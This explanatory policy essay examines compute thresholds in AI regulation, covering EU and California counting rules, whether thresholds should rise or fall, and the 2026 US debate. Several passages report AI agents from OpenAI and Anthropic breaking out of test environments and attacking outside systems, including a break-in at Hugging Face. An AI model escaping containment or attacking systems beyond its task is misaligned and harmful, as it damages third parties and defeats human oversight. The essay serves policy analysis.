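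For this reason, published figures typically cover only the final pre-training run, not earlier tests or later fine-tuning, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains. That convention would leave out the post-training of DeepSeek-R1, which used about 20 per cent of the model's compute. Erben and colleagues think this post-training improved the model's reasoning far more than its share of compute would suggest, though they caution that one model may not be typical. They also admit that they would not have expected such a shift a year earlier.

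The AI Act already covers some of this. Its recital 111 (an explanatory passage in the preamble) defines cumulative compute as covering the activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also set the 10^23 indicator, give detailed counting rules in an annex. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has a single sentence on what to count, which includes compute for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ...".

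| Computation | EU guidelines, July 2025 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counted | Counted by name |
| Training a separate model to score answers | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counted unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned |
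| Fine-tuning of another company's model | Makes the modifier a provider above one third of the original compute | Added to the original run |
| Reasoning when the model is in use | Not counted | Not mentioned |

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model typically makes many attempts at a problem, receives a score for each, and learns to favour the kind that scored well. For a model with N parameters, writing an attempt takes 2N operations per token, because it requires only forward passes, and learning from it takes a further 6N. Writing therefore accounts for a quarter of the total if the model learns from every attempt, but more than three quarters if it learns from only one in ten, since each 6N of learning then requires 20N of writing.

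AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, is an extreme case. It learned entirely by playing against itself, and searched through possible continuations before each move. According to Erben and colleagues, the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, whereas learning from the move took about 10^11 FLOP, so counting only the learning step would leave out more than 99 per cent of the computation. They would include the search, because the games depended on the program's ability at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

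The European Commission does not discuss this case, but its general rule leads to the same answer, because a developer checking for systemic risk should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission excludes the training of "reward models", the separate models that score attempts. For models without systemic risk, it counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. The same reinforcement-learning run can therefore add much less to the total used for the 10^23 threshold than to the total used for the 10^25 threshold.

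SB 53 names reinforcement learning but doesn't specify which parts of it count towards the threshold. It would be odd to count the computation used to update the model and leave out the computation used to generate the attempts it learns from, but the law has no explicit instruction on this.

### Training data from another model

Training on synthetic data uses compute in three ways: to train the model that generates the data, to run that model, and to train the new model on the result. Everyone counts the third, and the dispute is mainly about whether to count the second.

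The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data are not publicly accessible, including the compute used for rejected samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it should count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. Public synthetic data are exempt because a developer may not be able to tell them apart from other public text.

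Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They compare such data to text written by people, since anyone who has a copy can store it and train other models on it. They also point out that the compute needed to produce one useful example varies widely with how many samples the developer rejects. They concede, though, that recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in the compute to be counted.

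This computation can also be hard to count in practice. A developer that buys text from another company's model usually can't see how many operations were used to generate it, and can't apply the 2N rule without knowing the model's size. UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers used for preference training, drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute.

The Commission's approach is closer to the recital, and it makes sense when a developer generates data on its own chips for one model. The exemption for public data is harder to defend in principle, because publishing text changes the model's official total without changing what the model learns from it. It is probably still necessary, because nobody can trace the origin of every page on the web.

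Distillation raises the question of whether to count the compute used to train the stronger "parent" model. The Commission leaves it out, and SB 53 doesn't mention it. A small model can therefore gain much of the ability of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and still have a very low total of its own. Adding the parent's compute would mislead in the other direction, because fifty small models trained on the same parent's outputs would each have 10^26 FLOP added to their totals, however little they had gained. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to convert a gain in ability from an outside model into a number of operations. Excluding the parent's compute is reasonable as accounting, but it makes the total a poor guide to what a distilled model can do. The distillation clause in New York's original RAISE Act would have filled part of this gap.

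### Building on an existing model

When the original developer keeps training its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and counts the additional compute towards its total, even after release. A developer whose model is below 10^25 FLOP must keep tracking the total and notify the Commission if later training pushes it above that threshold.

A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version, with legal duties of its own, only if the modification makes a significant difference. The Commission's indicator of this is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original total, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model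 or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose one.

The European threshold is a fraction because fine-tuning on a given amount of text takes more operations when the model is larger, so a fixed number would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed number. According to a California State Assembly analysis, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. That is 30 per cent of the original training compute for a model of 10^26 FLOP, close to the European fraction, but only 3 per cent for one of 10^27.

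The European fallback is oddly strict for very large models. A company modifying a model known to have taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train has a limit of about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If nobody outside the original developer can estimate the total, the limit is 50 times lower.

Few companies will reach either figure soon. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers becoming providers as exceptional, and the guidelines call the rule primarily forward-looking. But a modification can matter even if it uses far less than a third of the original compute. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 45 to 68 per cent after fine-tuning with about 2 per cent of the original compute. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025)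 proposes looking at changes in the model's behaviour instead. That is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but a company can't measure the change until it has modified the model.

SB 53 adds the compute used to modify a model to the compute used in its original training run, so a lightly fine-tuned version of a model above 10^26 operations is also above 10^26. Fine-tuning such a model probably doesn't make a company a "frontier developer", because the law reserves that term for someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. This most naturally means that the company must have used that much itself, but the wording could be clearer.

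Developers can also combine several existing models into one. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that joins ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into a mixture-of-experts model. Adding up their compute gives 10^26 FLOP, while counting only the largest model gives 10^25. They prefer counting only the largest, because joining models tends to bring together abilities they already have rather than create new ones. The Commission's guidelines require counting the compute behind all the combined weights, which points to 10^26. The two methods differ by a factor of ten, as do the European and American thresholds.

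### A worked example

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model and 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. It also spends 2 × 10^24 generating synthetic training data, and keeps one sample in ten. No other computation falls within any of the rules. The total depends on what it includes:

| What is counted | Total | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 6.0 × 10^24 | Below |
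| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9.0 × 10^24 | Below |
| The same, plus generation of the samples kept | 9.2 × 10^24 | Below |
| The same, plus generation of all samples | 1.1 × 10^25 | Above |

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the last row is correct if the synthetic data are not public, and the law then presumes that the model poses systemic risk. If the data are public, the second row is correct and the presumption does not apply. Erben and colleagues would also use the second row. The developer is supposed to estimate the total before pre-training begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

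The difference between 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 is smaller than the error the Commission allows. It accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 per cent. A reported 9 × 10^24 could mean an actual figure anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, and a reported 1.1 × 10^25 could mean one from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25, so both ranges include the threshold.

The method of measurement matters just as much. Developers may calculate the total either from the model's size and training text or from chip-hours. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of such estimates, which differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. If this developer calculated 9 × 10^24 from the model's size and training text and 1.26 × 10^25 from chip-hours, the mean would be just under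 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold even without the synthetic data.

The same uncertainty would arise under California's SB 53 if every figure were ten times larger. Pre-training and reinforcement learning would total 9 × 10^25, below the 10^26 threshold, but adding data generation would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the law doesn't settle whether to include it.

Counting all the computation makes the total in this example 1.8 times the pre-training figure. This broader count is worth having, but if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it offsets only about half a year of algorithmic progress under a fixed threshold. It also makes a threshold chosen with pre-training figures in mind stricter when regulators start counting the rest.

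### Reasoning when the model is in use

Inference compute is the largest item that both sets of rules leave out. A model can use more of it by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Erben and colleagues, drawing on a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, note that such techniques may allow a smaller model to match a larger one that answers directly. Developers can therefore achieve some capabilities either by training more or by using more compute for each answer.

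How much training compute can be replaced by extra inference compute varies with the task. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that normally needs 10^26 FLOP of training needs only 10^24 when the model reasons for longer or tries repeatedly. In the real case of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, better training methods probably also contributed to the tenfold saving, so extra inference alone saved less than that.

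Adding inference compute to the training total would not solve the problem. By the 2N rule, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, needs about 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. It would have to do this more than four billion times to match its training compute. A hundred attempts at a hard problem might make a real difference to the answer but would barely change the total. Counting all customer use would make the total very large, but it would then mostly measure the model's popularity.

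Erben and colleagues, including Lennart Heim, consider inference by users outside the scope of thresholds aimed at developers, because people adopt inference techniques after the developer has released the model. They would count inference that forms part of training, as in AlphaGo Zero. Their argument works well for techniques that customers add themselves, but it is less convincing when the developer has trained the model to reason at length and sells it with a high-effort setting, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

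Ansari finds that none of the threshold rules he reviews imposes any duty based on inference compute. Like Heim and Koessler, he would keep thresholds only as a first filter. The main reply is that reasoning can only build on what the base model has learned, so training compute still limits what reasoning can achieve. A weak model may reason for a long time and still fail. Erben and colleagues broadly support this view, describing extensive pre-training as a foundation for later techniques and reporting that small models tuned for reasoning seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones.

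But that foundation may not need to be very large. Erben and colleagues cite research suggesting that reasoning improves across a broader range of tests once a model has about 1.6 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens would take about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the European threshold. This suggests that a model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP can benefit from longer reasoning, though it does not show that such a model could rival the best ones.

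The European Commission takes some account of how people will use a model when a developer disputes its classification. It strongly advises the developer to submit any information relevant to the model's capabilities, including the tools the model is expected to use and how much text it can handle at once. This applies only to models that have already triggered a notification. For a model below the threshold, the Commission would have to act on its own initiative or on an alert from its scientific panel.

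## Should the number go down, go up or stay?

The threshold should fall if it is meant to mark a fixed level of danger, and rise if it is meant to identify the most capable models of the day. A threshold that never changes serves neither purpose well after a few years, though it can be a tolerable compromise where the duties it triggers are light. Much of the American argument over 10^25 FLOP is between people who want the threshold to serve different purposes.

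At first, one threshold could target a level of performance and still spare small developers, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues. This was plausible in 2023, because the models with the most worrying abilities were also the most expensive to train. As training methods improve, those two groups of models overlap a little less each year.

### Two thresholds from one starting point

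A fixed-capability threshold always marks the same level of capability, so it has to fall at the same rate as the compute needed to reach that level. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a threshold that starts at T0 is T0 / g^t after t years.

A frontier-relative threshold is a fraction of the largest training run to date. If the largest run grows by a factor of r each year, the threshold rises to

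T(t) = T0 × r^t

The gap between them is (g × r)^t. With Epoch AI's estimate of 5x a year for r, an efficiency factor of 3 and a starting point of 10^25 FLOP, the two thresholds separate quickly:

| Years later | Fixed-capability threshold | Frontier-relative threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 | 15x |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 225x |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.25 × 10^27 | about 3,400x |

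European negotiators agreed on 10^25 roughly three years ago. A threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 would be lower than Gopher's training compute, and a run of that size costs about $260,000 at Heim and Koessler's chip-rental prices. Epoch AI had already counted at least 324 models above 10^23 in 2025, so the lower threshold would probably cover hundreds by now. The higher threshold, 1.25 × 10^27, would cover none of the models Epoch AI has listed.

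The largest publicly known training runs have grown more slowly than 5x a year. The European threshold was half of GPT-4's estimated compute. Half the compute of Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knew of in September 2026, is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still almost 700 times the fixed-capability threshold. If the largest runs stopped growing, a frontier-relative threshold would stop rising, but a fixed-capability threshold would have to keep falling as algorithms improved.

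How far the threshold would have to fall is very uncertain. Epoch AI's range for g is 2x to 50x a year, so the right figure after three years could be anywhere between 1.25 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^19 operations. A single A100 chip running at its rated speed would perform the lower number in about three days.

Each threshold also depends on an assumption that is often false. Lowering the number in step with g assumes that every developer uses up-to-date methods, so the law would also cover a university group whose older method produces a much weaker model. Raising it with the largest runs assumes that those runs produce the most capable models, which they have not done reliably since GPT-4.

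### More builders and stronger leaders

There are reasonable arguments for both lowering and raising the threshold, because efficiency helps all developers at once. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) combine better algorithms and cheaper chips into one quantity, the performance a developer gets for its money, and describe two effects of its growth. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model to any given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer gets a better model for the same spending. This includes the biggest spenders, so they can reach new capabilities first and stay ahead even while their older capabilities spread.

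The two effects together give society a period of warning. Suppose a leading company reaches a dangerous capability with a run that costs R times what some smaller developer can spend. If the smaller developer's budget never grows, it catches up after

ln R / ln(g × h) years

where h is the yearly improvement in computation per dollar. Heim and Koessler's figure of a doubling every 2.1 years makes h about 1.4.

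| Efficiency factor g | Follower spends a tenth | Follower spends a hundredth | Follower spends a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 10 | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 50 | 0.5 years | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |

These figures are rough. Small developers may gain less than average from new designs, which would lengthen the warning time, while distillation would shorten it.

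Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that, because the largest investors tend to develop new capabilities first, it matters most that these investors test their models for emerging risks, share what they find and release models carefully. They also argue that governments should prepare for many people to have those capabilities, by building defences against harmful models or slowing the spread of the most dangerous abilities. The first argument favours a threshold that rises with the compute the leading developers use. Slowing the spread of a specific ability calls for a threshold that falls as that ability takes less compute to develop.

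### Do leaders find the danger in time?

A rising threshold protects people only if a leading developer reaches the dangerous capability before others do, recognises it and tells the people who need to prepare, and those people finish preparing before the capability spreads. There is little direct evidence on this whole sequence, though there is some on the individual steps.

Leading companies will probably be the first to build models with new abilities. Even David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser and a critic of Anthropic's proposals, wrote on 13 September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI "have a duopoly on frontier intelligence", in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints. But the first model with a new ability may not come from one of the largest training runs, even if a leading company trains it, so a regulator who watched only runs near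 the maximum size could miss it.

Recognising the danger is harder. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face. An outside organisation suffered the first harm even though the company was looking for the danger.

Reporting also takes time. Anthropic proposes that the largest developers publish a risk report at least every six months and report critical incidents to the government within 15 days. A danger that a developer found just after one risk report could stay unpublished for nearly six months, unless a new release or an incident led the developer to disclose it sooner. At the fastest rate in the table, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would catch up in about the same time.

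Preparation is probably the weakest part. Anthropic writes that the most important defences, including disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure, "take years to build and cannot be stood up in a crisis". If g is 10, a follower spending a hundredth of the leader's budget catches up in less than two years. That much warning might be enough to fix a known set of software flaws, but it looks too short for most of the defences Anthropic lists. If g is 3 and the follower is far behind, there might be time. The premise is therefore much more plausible for defences that take months than for those that take years, and governments would do well to start on the slow ones before any leader reports a danger.

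Openly released models can end the warning period much sooner. A Chinese developer released the weights of a strong model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) points out that American regulators can't directly control such a release, and that companies and governments elsewhere may be able to download, adapt and run the model. The waiting time in the table then applies only to the first developer willing to publish, because everyone else gets the capability on release without needing a training budget.

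Sacks used Kimi K3 to argue that American rules would give Chinese developers an opening. Two months later he wrote about a duopoly and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI claimed their lead was widening. Both positions can be true, because leaders can pull further ahead (the performance effect) while the abilities they had a year earlier become available to almost anyone (the access effect).

### Other reasons to move the number

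Heim and Koessler don't think it's obvious which way a threshold should move. Their main reason for lowering it is that algorithms are improving. Their discussion of post-training suggests another reason. They cite estimates that post-training can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more training compute, so a model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP might perform like one pre-trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. They still recommend counting only pre-training compute. A regulator who took that advice but cared about what the finished model can do would need a lower threshold from the start.

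Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise the threshold. Regulators may learn that models just above it pose little risk, and could then concentrate on riskier ones. And as training gets cheaper, the rules will cover developers with modest resources, making compliance more burdensome and oversight more expensive. Heim and Koessler attribute this to better algorithms as well as cheaper chips, but only cheaper chips lower the price of 10^25 operations. By their figures, the cost of such a run would fall from about $7 million to $2.6 million in three years. Better algorithms affect the number of developers above the threshold indirectly, by making the run more worthwhile.

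Two further factors on their list can push either way. One is the number, skill and determination of people who want to misuse AI. The other is how well society copes with attacks and accidents, which depends on things like competent and well-funded institutions. Both can go into the earlier formula. Let a be the factor by which, each year, better defences raise the effective compute an attacker needs in order to do the same harm. A threshold that marks a fixed level of harm is then

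T(t) = T0 × (a / g)^t

If defences improve as fast as methods (a equals g), the threshold can stay where it is. If g is 3 and a is 2, a threshold of 10^25 should fall to about 3 × 10^24 after three years, which is eight times what it would be if defences hadn't improved. If the number of attackers grows and defences don't improve, a is below 1 and the threshold has to fall faster than methods improve.

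Nobody knows *a* precisely, and it surely differs between dangers. Finding flaws in software helps whichever side acts on them first. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that models that find critical vulnerabilities at scale can help secure important systems, but also raise the stakes for hospitals and the power grid. If a hospital's software supplier runs a leading model on its own code before attackers have anything comparable, the hospital may become safer. Biology looks less favourable to defenders. Anthropic warns that the abilities that speed up drug discovery can also make dangerous viruses cheaper and easier to develop, and some defences, such as stockpiles, take years to build.

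A single threshold can't track both dangers if defences against one improve much faster than defences against the other. The revoked American executive order set a separate, lower threshold for models trained on biological data. That is one solution for specialised models, but it doesn't help with a general-purpose model that poses both dangers.

How much an error in the threshold matters depends on the duty attached. A number that is too low wastes a little time if crossing it only requires a notification, but if it requires an annual outside audit, a small developer has to pay for one even if its model isn't dangerous. Heim and Koessler would also let a compute threshold trigger precautionary safeguards, provided the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary. So a government can reasonably keep a fairly low threshold for light duties and reserve expensive duties for models that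 testing has shown to be risky.

### The American dispute over 10^25

Anthropic chose 10^25 FLOP as its estimate of the compute needed to train a dangerous model. This ties the threshold to a fixed level of capability, so if the estimate is right today, the number should be lower next year as algorithms become more efficient. Anthropic partly accepts this, and suggests that a capability test might eventually supplement the compute threshold. But while it would adjust the $500 million revenue test for inflation, it proposes no similar formula for compute, only a yearly review of the criteria.

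Sacks judges the threshold by whether it marks the frontier. In September he complained that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted their preferred evaluators "to police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". When Anthropic's draft bill began circulating in October, he headed a post "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him. By public estimates the largest training runs are about 50 times that size, so 10²⁵ is clearly no longer the frontier. But this doesn't count against a threshold meant to mark danger, because a model can fall behind the frontier without becoming any safer.

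The pressure over the FLOP figure came mostly from Sacks's side. AI safety advocates also attacked the draft, but they did so saying it made a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised a revision, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, sorted the criticism into four points, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. None concerned the compute threshold: they were the overriding of state laws, the burden of proof for blocking a model, the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic, and whether the proposal had caught up with the summer's incidents.

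On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an outline for broader legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his proposals included:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent testing, with government authority to block models that testers find unsafe
- outside evaluators working inside companies with access like an employee's
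- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to develop its successors
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further.

The last of these, as the Greek technology outlet Infocom describes it, is a power to block the training or use of a model whose capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safety and security. Infocom's account of the proposals contains no FLOP figure. A capability limit of this kind wouldn't need adjusting for efficiency, because it refers to what the model can do rather than how it was made. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so for the assessment before training, a law would need some advance indicator of which planned runs are serious enough to assess, and compute is the obvious candidate.

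Amodei also wants to lengthen the warning period. He called for blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, ending remote access to data centres from there, and taking stronger measures against distillation. By the formula above, cutting a follower's compute from a tenth of the leader's to a hundredth would add about 1.6 years if g is 3, and about 0.9 years if g is 10. Either would give defenders more time than the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which is meant to keep people in control while AI systems help to build better ones. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version of that wait on its own, and that it had put off pre-training its next advanced model by at least six weeks.

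### Does the company-size test already answer Sacks?

Sacks responded to Amodei the same day. According to EconoTimes, he said a 10^25 threshold would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers that companies with more resources could absorb more easily. His economic reasoning is sound, because an audit or a testing programme has a large fixed cost, which takes up a bigger share of a small company's budget, and rules of this kind can protect established companies from competition.

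The objection mostly doesn't apply to Anthropic's June framework, though. A developer with a model above 10^25 FLOP is covered only if it also has $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. A start-up that rents $7 million of chip time for a 10^25 FLOP run, earns $30 million a year and spends $100 million on research would have no duties under the framework. To be covered through its research budget, it would have to spend ten times as much on research, or about 140 times the price of the run.

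According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the combined test would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP included twelve developers by mid-2025, so if that is right, the size test would exempt more than half of them. The Next Web's list may be slightly too short, since a large foreign company such as ByteDance could also meet the spending test.

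Even Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, has argued for something similar. In *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds*, it argues that compute thresholds often fail to exempt small developers, partly because small teams can build costly models. It prefers a revenue threshold, and would also rather regulate how people use AI than how companies develop it. It would probably dislike the spending half of Anthropic's test, which could cover a well-funded laboratory before it has any sales. But a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year can afford an audit, so it isn't a small developer in the sense that matters to Sacks's argument.

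Neither the EconoTimes report nor the 24/7 Wall St. item includes a reply from Sacks to the size test. His objection would regain most of its force if the draft bill left the test out, but the bill is meant to turn the June framework into legislation, so it probably keeps the test.

Sacks has a stronger point when he says "eventually." AI companies' revenues are growing much faster than prices, so even if the threshold is adjusted for inflation, more companies will pass $500 million each year. These will be substantial businesses, but they may be well behind the frontier, and Sacks could fairly ask why they need the same rules as OpenAI. Smaller companies may also be affected indirectly. Baker Botts advises businesses that buy or depend on advanced AI to discuss safety testing and incident reporting with their suppliers now, because these are likely to shape future contracts.

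Sacks doesn't mention a drawback of the size test. It exempts the small developers who gain most from the access effect, however dangerous their models become. Anthropic justifies the 10^25 threshold by the danger of the models above it, yet a small company could train a model far above it and have no obligations under the proposal. In practice the proposal would cover only a handful of very large companies, and the compute threshold would only show whether they are training powerful models.

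Raising that figure would do little for the developers Sacks wants to protect, because the size test already exempts them. If it were 10^26, the law would stop covering most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, if the company's account of them is right. If it were 10^27, Sacks's benchmark for a leading model, the law would not cover Grok 4.

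## Who can change the number, and by what rule?

The European Commission can change the EU's 10^25 threshold on its own authority, while changing California's 10^26 threshold requires the Legislature to pass a new law. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to act, and California's first formal review is due by 1 January 2027. Lawmakers could instead write an updating rule into the law, such as dividing the threshold by a fixed factor each year. Such a rule would be predictable but would rely on an estimate of algorithmic progress that could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. If the aim is to mark a fixed level of capability, even an inaccurate rule would probably work better than leaving the threshold unchanged.

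### The Commission's power to amend

Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows the Commission to amend the threshold through a delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself and which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object in time. The Commission can use this power to keep the thresholds in line with the "state of the art" after developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

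Those instructions can conflict. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if it marks a level of capability, but keeping up with the state of the art would normally mean raising it. The Commission has to decide which matters more. A call to "update" the threshold could mean either change.

The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 about revising the threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher number, to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism for developers to contest the presumption of risk. The Act already lets a developer argue that its model is an exception, so the experts presumably wanted a clearer or easier procedure.

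Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have left only Grok 3 and possibly Claude Opus 4 above it, out of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. Almost every developer on the list, including France's Mistral, would have fallen outside the presumption, although the Commission could still have designated individual models. France and Germany based their case on the cost of compliance, so it would have been the same whether or not the models had become safer.

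The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. That was reasonable, since the Commission could change the number without new legislation. But it also meant that the Commission could delay the change while the simplification law went ahead. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (9 April 2026) that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months.

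The simplification law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), probably did not change the threshold. Its opening recitals explain changes to the rules on high-risk systems, staff training, bias checks, and AI-generated intimate images. In a consolidated text of the AI Act dated 27 July 2026, almost three weeks after the Omnibus, Article 51 still classifies models by their "high impact capabilities".

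The Commission can also change the threshold's reach without a delegated act. In 2025 it raised its indicator for general-purpose models tenfold, to 10^23, between the draft and final guidelines. It could also revise its counting rules through guidelines, though this would mainly affect models already near 10^25.

### California's review

California's SB 53 was originally closer to the European arrangement. The version that the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in July 2025 let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. By September, lawmakers had responded to opponents' concerns by removing that power. According to the committee (2025), they replaced it with a yearly report in which the California Department of Technology recommends changes of scope to the Legislature. They also narrowed the bill by raising the revenue test from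 $100 million to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

SB 53 asks the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models at the frontier of AI development. It also asks for simple definitions that developers can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and easy to apply before training, but only moderately easy for outsiders to verify.

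Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says some of the company's 2026 models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, the department could recommend lowering the number to keep the law focused on the frontier, though that focus would once have been a reason to raise it along with the largest training runs. Developers would have plenty of notice, because the Legislature would have to pass a bill and the governor sign it.

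Governor Newsom also ordered a separate, faster review in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes an order focused on outside evaluators, checks on companies' safety frameworks, emergency shutdowns and incident reporting. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and the governor announced its recommendations two days later.

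The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises those recommendations. The state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and use, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit AI systems that design their own successors. Neither this summary nor the longer list in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) includes a change to the 10^26 threshold. The closest item on the longer list would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. The state would learn about a company's research, but the law would still cover the same models.

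The recommendations have no legal force unless the Legislature enacts them (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Members could introduce new bills from 7 December. If they adopt these ideas, the threshold will matter more, because constant outside testing would cost developers much more than their present duties under SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) include the choice of companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

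A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would let a regulator update the number without waiting for the Legislature, much as the earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General do. One of the initiative's tests for identifying large AI companies is training compute above 10^26 FLOP, "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation".

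### Did the threshold exclude the Hugging Face attack?

McCandlish blamed the 10^26 threshold, as ITHome reported, for leaving the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation.

California officials seem to have had a different reason. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which most naturally refers to the severity of the incident rather than the compute used to train the model. According to CalMatters, developers have to report only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A break-in at another company can fall short of that standard, however much training compute the model used.

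OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of the models involved, so the compute threshold might also have excluded them. But lowering the threshold would not have been enough to make the attack reportable. California's November recommendations would address the reporting problem more directly by widening the range of incidents that companies must report and, as Jefferson Public Radio explains, cutting the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

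### Leaving it to officials

An official with the power to amend the threshold can use the latest evidence, including confidential figures from developers, and can respond to a sudden advance. But the official has to know what the threshold is for and be willing to defend a change. Companies newly brought under the law by a lower threshold will object, and raising it releases companies that other people think are dangerous. Leaving the threshold alone is usually the easiest choice politically, even though the level of capability it marks keeps changing.

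The cost of delay is easy to calculate. If methods improve by a factor of g each year and the number doesn't move for L years, a threshold meant to mark a fixed capability ends up too high by a factor of

g^L

If g is 3, a yearly review followed by immediate action keeps the error at or below 3x. If the Legislature takes another two years to act on the review, the error can reach 27x. If g is 6, the error can reach 216x over the same three years. A review date helps only if somebody has to make a decision soon afterwards, but California's department can comply fully with SB 53 by sending the Legislature a report, even if the Legislature ignores it.

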